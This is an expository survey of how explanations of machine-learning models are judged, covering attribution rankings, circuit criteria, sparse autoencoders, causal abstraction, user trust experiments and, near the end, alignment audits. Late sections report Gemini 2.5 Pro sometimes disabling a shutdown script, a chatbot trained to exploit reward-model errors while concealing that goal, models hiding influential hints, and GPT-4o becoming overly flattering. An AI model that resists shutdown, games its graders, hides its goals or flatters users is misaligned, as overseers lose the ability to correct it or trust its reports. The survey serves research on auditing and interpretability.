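The impossibility theorem about rankings assumes only that models disagree, not that features are correlated. Correlation makes disagreement likely, because a model can rely on one feature instead of another with little loss of accuracy. But two uncorrelated features of almost equal importance could also swap ranks. A researcher can therefore learn more from retraining the model a few times than from checking correlations.

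The contradiction in the lender's reasons arises only when we don't know how the model would treat an applicant with both a home and a guarantor. Suppose we query the model for such an applicant and it returns a secured loan. "Owns a home" is then a correct reason for Ann, and Ben's becomes "has a guarantor and does not own a home". Both reasons are coherent, and neither contains an unnecessary value. With two yes-or-no features, one query is enough, but with many features there are too many combinations to check.

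Whether anyone wanted all the properties at once also matters. One of Amgoud and Cooper's contradictory sets contains success, non-triviality, feasibility and novelty. It requires a non-empty explanation whose values are all present in the case and all absent from it. This is impossible, but no designer would ask for it, because feasibility and novelty are meant for different types of counterfactual.

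Different people can also need rankings with different properties. A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease needs a result that stays the same when the model is retrained, and loses little if two measures of tumour size are tied. Someone refused a loan needs to know about the model used in that decision. That model's ranking can be both faithful and total, and it doesn't change unless the lender replaces the model.

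Averaging SHAP values across models could make the applicant's explanation worse. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used. They recommend averaging in this situation because it gives every applicant a stable reason. But the top factor in the average might be one that the lender's own model barely used, and US lenders must accurately describe the factors they considered. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the order of the factors may change after retraining.

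## What is asked of explanations of a network's internals?

Attributions that satisfy implementation invariance depend only on a network's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, however, is the study of how a network computes its outputs, so its explanations of two networks should differ if the networks reach the same answers through different computations. Because an explanation must therefore do more than match the outputs, researchers in the field have proposed further properties it should have.

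### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. They wanted a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. A faithful circuit performs the task as well as the whole model. A complete circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains no irrelevant components.

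All three tests use knockouts, in which the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its average over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that the head is passing on a name, but not which name. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average value.

Let F be the average gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. F(M) is the gap for the whole model, and F(C) is the gap after knocking out every head outside the circuit C. The criteria are then:

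- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. The circuit and the model should stay alike when they lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Once K is gone, losing v as well should make a clear difference.

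The model's gap was 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit came within 0.1, so it was more faithful by this measure. But it was clearly incomplete, because knocking out random sets of heads, or all heads with the same function, hurt the simpler circuit much more than the model.

The larger circuit passed those two tests of completeness. Wang and colleagues could not try every possible K, so they also searched for the worst sets one head at a time. They found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the model's whole score. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1%. The tests covered only attention heads and left the feed-forward layers in place, even though the model cannot do the task without them.

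The circuit also suggested a way to fool the model. Since the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. Adding a sentence that did this raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while adding another mention of the already repeated name did not raise it. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

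#### How circuit completeness differs from the completeness axiom

In an earlier example, the score is 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.4 if C is present. The attribution (0.6, 0, 0.4) satisfies the completeness axiom because its values add up to the full score of 1, even though B gets 0.

If A, B and C are components of a network, the circuit {A, C} is faithful, since it scores 1 by itself, but not complete. Knocking out A lowers the circuit's score to 0.4, while the model's score stays at 1 because B takes over. The axiom requires the numbers to account for the whole output, while the circuit criterion requires the explanation to include every contributing component, even spares.

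### Minimality against completeness

GPT-2 small has spares of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers suspect the spares come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

A complete circuit has to include backup components, but they would fail a simple test of minimality. If A and B back each other up in the circuit {A, B, C}, removing either one alone doesn't lower the score, so neither seems necessary. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the tester remove other components first, because removing A does lower the score once B is gone.

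Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that the three criteria are in tension and that a circuit cannot always satisfy them all. Whether this is true depends on what counts as "small" and "large". If small means zero and large means anything above zero, a circuit that satisfies all three always exists. To find one, we can start with the whole model, which is faithful and complete by definition, and remove a head that makes no difference whichever set K of other heads we knock out. The remaining circuit is still faithful and complete, so we can repeat this until every remaining head makes a difference for some K.

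The criteria can conflict when they are applied with practical thresholds. Suppose 100 heads each contribute 0.5% of the score, and we require every head in a circuit to change the score by at least 1%. No head qualifies, so the circuit is empty and therefore not faithful.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

To train a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few dictionary components, researchers commonly minimise

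‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (total size of the components' weights)

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, the other term rewards sparsity, and λ sets the balance. For example, a dictionary with the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the activation (3, 1) exactly by using both. With only one component, the best it can do is (3, 0), which has a squared error of 1.

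Adding (3, 1) to the dictionary seems to remove the trade-off, since one component now gives a perfect reconstruction. But if we kept adding entries until every activation had its own, the reconstructions would be perfectly sparse and accurate, and we would learn nothing about what the activations have in common.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony, which counts the parts of an explanation, from conciseness, which is the length of its description in bits. Specifying one entry takes 1 bit in a dictionary of two entries and 20 bits in a dictionary of about a million, so conciseness, unlike sparsity, penalises large dictionaries. They report that replacing sparsity with description length helped avoid unwanted splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

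Accurate reconstruction also does not show that the network uses the components, because some have little effect on its output. Researchers therefore often replace h with ĥ and check how well the model still performs. The result can also depend on the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

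### Short proofs against tight bounds

If an explanation captures how a model works, it should help us prove that the model is accurate without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend most to the largest number and copy it.

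A good proof of a model's accuracy is short, meaning a computer can check it in few operations, and tight, meaning the accuracy it guarantees is close to the real accuracy. The models' real accuracy averaged 99.92%.

| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | all 16.8 million inputs, with no explanation | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the division of the model into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
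| Sub-cubic | the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker because it has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

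How much accuracy a short proof loses depends partly on how faithful the explanation is. Several of the proofs replace the model's attention pattern with a simplified version. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose real pattern was closer to the simplified one.

Assuming the worst is also the main obstacle to using this method on larger models. A proof has to assume that small errors reinforce each other unless we know how they combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Their models had only one layer and no feed-forward part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

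### Several explanations can pass the same tests

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These algorithms produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for explanations.

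A search that began with circuits found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logic gates. A search that began with an algorithm, then looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps under interventions, found 159 perfect matches for two candidate algorithms, with at least one for each.

The problem grew with network size. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid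 circuits.

In these counts, an explanation consists of logic gates, and two explanations conflict if they give different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different neurons. The second kind of conflict may be harmless, since a network can contain two copies of the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also judged circuits only by their outputs. Wang and colleagues' completeness test might have excluded some circuits that omit backup components, but it would not have shown which interpretation of a circuit is right. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

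These explanations all describe one fixed network, whereas the conflicting feature rankings in the previous section came from separately trained models. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is only meant to help people predict or control the network. It matters more if someone wants to know which algorithm the network really uses.

### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

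The algorithm-first search relies on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if intervening on either has the same effect. For example, adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If we copy the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first, the algorithm returns 81 instead of 91. If copying part of the network's activation from the second sum into the first also produces 81, this is evidence that the part represents the carry. Researchers score a match by the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

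The network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply a reversible map that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then reverse the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets these conditions:

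- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If an activation identifies the input, a complex enough map can recover the input from it, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The computation then happens in the map instead of the network.

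Their experiments went further than the theorem, because complex maps also matched networks that could not do the task. On sentences like those of Wang and colleagues, these maps scored 100% even for language models with random weights. Linear maps scored near 100% only for the fully trained model. The complex maps did badly on names absent from their training data, so testing on new data can expose some false matches.

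The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks.

#### False matches with linear maps

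*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can find a variable that the network does not use. Suppose one coordinate of an activation, g, is −1 if a sentence's subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman. Another coordinate, n, determines the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. For a sentence about one man, both g and n are −1.

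We can rewrite (g, n) as (g, w), where w = n − g. For this sentence, w is 0. If we copy in g = 1 from a sentence about a woman, keep w at 0 and reverse the map, n becomes w + g = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The network never uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, but gender appears to control it here because the map has linked two unrelated coordinates.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a similar false match for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Swapping the supposed carry worked well, but removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seemed to need them. The researchers caution that a model can sometimes compensate for missing parts. *Parasite Features* concludes that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.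 *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable.

### Explanatory virtues

If several explanations pass the causal tests, researchers need other reasons to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they consider signs that an explanation is true. They take these from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science:

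| Account | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | accuracy (the explanation makes the observed data probable), precision (it makes narrow predictions), prior probability |
| Thomas Kuhn | accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness (success with new data) |
| David Deutsch | falsifiability, being hard to vary (no small change gives a better balance of accuracy and complexity) |
| Nomological | appeal to general laws |

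They also split accuracy into how well an explanation accounts for each observation separately and how well it connects them. They call the second part co-explanation:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

Here E is the explanation and the x's are observations. The value is positive if E makes the observations more probable together than we would expect from their separate probabilities. Unification, which they equate with Kuhn's scope, is the average of this value over the possible data.

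Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to four methods: clustering of inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs. They find that researchers often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Clusters do not describe a causal mechanism. Explanations from sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features. Researchers who study circuits usually explain one behaviour at a time and pay little attention to the parts that circuits share. Compact proofs do best, because they directly reward both accuracy and simplicity.

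These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on a rubric, and nobody has shown by experiment that the virtues lead to truer explanations of networks. The formulas also apply only to explanations that assign probabilities to data, which a circuit diagram does not do without further assumptions. For XOR, the virtues may not distinguish the two algorithms, because both predict the same outputs and each can use three gates.

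Studying more behaviours might help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text and are reused by models for many tasks. But the induction heads that Wang and colleagues found in their circuit helped mark the position of the repeated name, so a component's usual role may not explain what it does in a new task.

Lee and colleagues have a shorter list. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to output masculine words could be responding to "doctor", which would suggest bias, or to "man", which would not. Only testing the model on sentences unlike its training text can distinguish the two interpretations.

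### Proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team proposed judging interpretability research mainly by what it achieves. The team had stopped aiming to fully reverse-engineer networks, which still seemed far out of reach. It recommended choosing a goal that matters for safety, and then a measurable task on current models, called a proxy task, where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal.

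The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. Its researchers had spent much of 2024 on them and had reduced the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but could not say what the remaining error meant in practice. They learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

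The team also advises trying the simplest method first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction had priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count confusion as a mechanistic explanation, because it does not describe the model's internals, but it led to a prediction that could have failed.

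The two approaches overlap because the team accepts a test of understanding as a proxy task. In such a test, a researcher can predict how a model will behave and check the prediction, or try to discover a goal that other researchers have trained into it.

A proxy can stop tracking its goal, especially once researchers optimise for it. For example, the team describes a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. To address this, the team says researchers should keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, test on different data, and adjust or replace the proxy when it does diverge.

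This answer gives no way to recognise when that has happened, which is difficult because the goal often concerns future models that nobody can test yet. But measures of explanation quality have the same problem. Reconstruction error was itself a proxy for understanding, and developers can raise comprehensiveness scores without improving the explanations. A proxy task at least has a stated goal, so other researchers can question whether the two are connected.

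Another objection is that short-term tasks may draw researchers away from theory. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, had argued a few months earlier that AI urgently needs deep causal theories, much as epidemiologists need genetics. But Potts also wanted more practical successes, and thought that safety gains had come mostly from other work, such as behavioural tests. For instance, when GPT-4o became too flattering, its developers found and fixed the problem without, as far as the public knows, identifying any circuit. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but expects too many to choose it because they find it more appealing.

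## Which properties help people decide when to trust a model?

The proxy tasks in the previous section test whether an explanation helps a researcher. Most people who see explanations have a different task. A doctor or a loan officer, for example, has to decide whether to follow a particular output.

### Warranted trust

Designers often say they add explanations to increase users' trust, which is an improvement only if the model deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. It defines both relative to a "contract", meaning something specific the user trusts the model to do, such as predicting correctly or ignoring an applicant's race. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness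 causes it.

Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by making the model better or worse and measuring how users' trust changes. The more closely trust follows the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. If doctors trust a diagnostic tool because its interface looks professional, making its predictions worse would not affect their trust, so that trust is unwarranted even if the tool happens to be accurate. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, so an explanation that leads people to distrust a bad model is successful.

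An explanation can also make a model more useful without changing its predictions. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, with an explanation that shows which kinds of cases it usually gets right, so users can follow it on those cases. But users need some idea of what good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree for a specialist medical problem is easy to read, but a layperson cannot tell whether its rules make sense and must rely on the tool's track record or an expert's opinion.

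Asking people how much they trust a model does not show whether their trust is warranted. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The correlation would be the same even if explanations increased trust in bad models as much as in good ones.

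### Do people follow the right outputs?

Instead of changing the model, most experiments give people a mixture of right and wrong outputs and record how often they follow each kind. For yes-or-no questions, a person's accuracy is then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that the person follows, and b is the share of wrong outputs that they follow. An explanation that helps people decide when to trust the model should raise a, lower b, or both.

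If an explanation makes people follow a model's correct and incorrect outputs more often by the same amount d, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d, where p is the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 84% of the time, following both kinds of output 10 percentage points more often would raise people's accuracy by 6.8 points, although they would be no better at spotting mistakes. If an experiment reports only overall accuracy, readers can therefore mistake blind acceptance for good judgement.

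*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations helped people do better, but in every one the model would have done better still by itself. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, for instance, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model scored 87% by itself.

They therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, they kept about 100 per condition. Some people saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

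On all three tasks, people with the model's help did better than people or the model alone, but explanations added no significant improvement. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence scores only and 88% with the main type of explanation added. On the beer reviews and logic questions, that type of explanation helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. But when the model was wrong about a book review, accuracy was 5% higher with explanations than with confidence scores alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the model less.

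Another version also explained the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then followed the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Disagreeing with the model helped only when they found the right answer themselves.

#### Explanations from language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with chatbot answers. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right on half of them. The researchers took the chatbot's text from real systems in 2024 and varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. An explanation here means supporting details for the answer, which may be unrelated to how the model produced it.

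| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column follows from the formula with p = 0.5. Its values are low because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers often sounded more likely than the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

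The choice of p, how often the chatbot is right, affects which kind of help looks best. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 72% with explanations and 69% with sources. Explanations would look better even though people would accept more of the wrong answers with explanations than with sources.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the twelve questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this comparison is weaker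 than the others.

#### The average over many studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, covers 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with a model and its explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with the model's output alone, a comparison that included 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. We would also expect a small average gain if explanations mainly made people accept more outputs from models that are usually right.

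These experiments mostly measure reliance, which is not quite the same as trust. Jacovi and colleagues say trust requires the user to have something to lose. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers, but Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount. A doctor who would be responsible for a mistake might check the explanations more carefully, or might have less time to check them.

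### Does seeing how the model works help people catch its mistakes?

The explanations in those experiments may not have been faithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, removed this doubt by showing some people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Its predictions were the same in every condition for nearly all apartments.

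People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but this did not lead them to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in the model, but their estimates did not reflect this.

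The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake *less* than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. Two further experiments support this explanation. When people estimated each price before seeing the model, those then shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

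Simplicity and transparency helped people predict the model's output, but predicting an output is different from knowing whether it is right. To catch the mistake, people had to notice something about the apartment that the model ignored, and even a perfectly faithful explanation leaves out what the model ignores.

### Which property suits which task?

Haag found no significant difference in performance between attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples. But two explanations of the same type can have very different properties. Nofshin and colleagues therefore used only attributions and varied their properties.

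They produced four kinds of attribution for each model. One was as faithful as possible. The other three were as faithful as possible while also being sparse (with only two non-zero numbers), robust (the same for every input), or both. The researchers measured faithfulness by how well the attributions reproduced the model's output near the input, which is a version of the function matching from the first section.

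People used the attributions for one of three tasks:

- **Forbidden feature:** decide whether the model used a feature that it should not use.
- **"What if" question:** decide whether the output would rise or fall if one feature changed.
- **Prediction:** work out the model's output.

#### Simulated users

Testing every combination of properties, models and tasks on people would be expensive, so Nofshin and colleagues began with simulated users. Each was a small decision tree that learned a task from ten examples with explanations. One version had a limited "cognitive budget" and used only the two largest attributions when predicting an output, as a hurried person might. The researchers ran 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, with models they had written so that the properties would conflict. Ten showed a difference between explanations, and the researchers picked four to test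 on people.

#### Real users

Of the 287 people they recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks. That left a median of 10 people for each kind of explanation in each of the four tests. Participants treated imaginary alien patients, advised by an "alien researcher", so that neither medical knowledge nor opinions about AI would affect the results. They studied ten examples and then answered 30 questions. One test used a timer to create pressure and imitate a limited cognitive budget.

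| Task | Best for simulated users | Significant differences, all participants | Significant differences, top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | faithful | faithful better than each of the others | the same |
| "What if" question | robust | robust better than sparse | robust better than each of the others |
| Prediction | faithful and sparse, about equally | faithful better than sparse and robust combined | faithful better than both robust kinds |
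| Prediction under time pressure | sparse | none | apparently, sparse better than faithful |

The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven were significant among all participants and 13 among the top half, and no significant difference was in the opposite direction to the predictions. Nofshin and colleagues report significance levels but no effect sizes, so we don't know how large the differences were.

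The results for the top half are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers selected the top half of each group by scores on the same test, which leaves about five people per group and removes much of the variation that a significance test has to account for. The result under time pressure is also unclear. The researchers report in the text that sparse explanations had an advantage over faithful ones (p < 0.01), but their table shows no significant difference among all participants, so the advantage probably appeared only in the top half.

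The forbidden-feature result is the strongest. The model often gave the forbidden feature a small weight. A sparse explanation kept only the two largest attributions, so it could show zero for a feature that the model had used. Participants with faithful explanations could check whether the feature's attribution was zero. This task is also the closest to warranted trust, because the user checks whether the model satisfies a particular contract.

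#### Why robustness helped with "what if" questions

The model in this test combined a steady trend with a ripple. One feature, for example, contributed 20x + 5 sin(20x) to the output. The slope of this curve ranges from −80 to 120, so a locally faithful attribution may be negative even though the curve rises overall. The ripple can change the output by at most 10, so increasing x by more than 0.5 always raises the output. The robust explanation gave the slope of the trend, 20, for every patient.

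Its advantage may therefore have come from describing the model at the right scale for the question. An explanation can capture the effect of a larger change better even if it is less faithful to the local slope, as with smoothed gradients and infidelity. A constant explanation might do worse for a model with a steep but steady curve and no ripple.

Participants' descriptions of their strategies suggest another reason. Several participants who were shown robust explanations did well by ignoring them and learning the pattern from the ten examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation is easier to ignore if it never changes.

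#### Detecting bias

Tadesse and colleagues use these results to match properties to tasks. They add that people detect a model's biases better with smooth explanations than with faithful ones, citing *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). That study tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios.

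Colin and colleagues compared existing methods, which differ in several properties at once. Their experiments are therefore weaker evidence about smoothness than Nofshin and colleagues' experiments are about robustness and sparsity.

### Is plausibility a legitimate aim?

The best argument for plausibility is that people cannot use an explanation that makes no sense to them. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, highlighted words that seemed unrelated to the model's behaviour confused people. In Nofshin and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 156 participants said they had no strategy, and this was more common when their explanations lacked the helpful property. People also need to compare the model's reasoning with what they know, and Jacovi and colleagues think an explanation can build trust by allowing this comparison.

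That comparison works only if bad reasoning is allowed to look bad. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its explanations look sensible for 90% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. When an explanation looks sensible, the chance that the output is right is then

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%

If the designer revises the explanations until 95% look sensible for right and wrong outputs alike, the chance that an output with a sensible explanation is right falls back to 80%, the same as with no explanation. Users who still treat a sensible explanation as evidence that the output is right will rely on the model too much. The contradictions in the Brazil answer were a sign that it might be wrong, and removing them without correcting the answer would probably have misled more people.

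People may also prefer explanations that do not help them. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the model's help useful when they saw explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when they saw only the model's confidence. Their decisions were no more accurate with the explanations than with the confidence alone. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a neuroradiology study in which people took detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 as a sign of competence and deferred to its recommendations even when these were wrong.

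Plausible explanations could still be useful if people ignore a model that is much more accurate than they are. By the formula above, following it more often would improve their decisions. But their trust would be unwarranted, because it would remain if the model got worse, and a company that benefits when people follow the model might have little reason to correct them. An up-to-date record of the model's accuracy could also encourage them to follow it, and would stop doing so if its performance fell.

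"Plausible" can mean either *comprehensible* or *convincing*. It is reasonable to make an explanation comprehensible, by using familiar terms and a manageable length, as long as its content stays faithful. But if the explanation is meant to help people decide when to trust the model, making it convincing is not a reasonable aim.

Designers can also make outputs easier to check. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* advises asking users why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. Links to sources helped in the chatbot experiment, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but did not open them.

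## What do alignment audits need from an explanation?

Alignment auditors look for hidden goals and behaviours, often without knowing in advance what these are, whereas someone deciding whether to follow a model's output already knows which output to question.

Ordinary safety tests check whether a model behaves badly. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) warns that a model could pass such tests for the wrong reasons, by learning how its developers grade it and giving them what they want to see. Asking the model about its goals may not reveal this, because it might lie without the auditor realising. Even a model that isn't trying to deceive can leave out what influenced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which models acted on a misleading hint in the prompt but never mentioned it in their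 written reasoning.

### An auditing game with a known answer

To test whether an audit works, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know. Anthropic made one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, which scores responses by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring any recipe that includes chocolate, and trained the chatbot to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited others too. These behaviours have nothing in common except that the chatbot believed reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that its general goal was a high score. The chatbot did not admit to this goal when asked.

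Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the goal. All but one could examine a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The key step was finding a small set of documents that described the reward-model errors. Teams also chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality, and wrote the start of its answers to see how it would continue them. When the model added chocolate to a sushi recipe, its only explanation was that chocolate gave depth of flavour.

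One researcher on the fastest team needed 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and found that one of the active features responded to text about reward-model errors. The researchers also found the same documents without looking inside the model, by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, although the feature had seemed to reveal something the model had learned but withheld from its answers.

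The autoencoder did better with an omelette recipe that contained chocolate. Searching for similar text returned only more recipes, but the autoencoder showed that features for reward-model errors were active while the model was writing the recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. The explanation gave the auditors a lead and a way to test it.

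Anthropic cautions against comparing methods based on the results of four teams, and notes that a real model's faults may not come from a small set of documents. It concludes that the work does not show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

### Testing tools on 56 models

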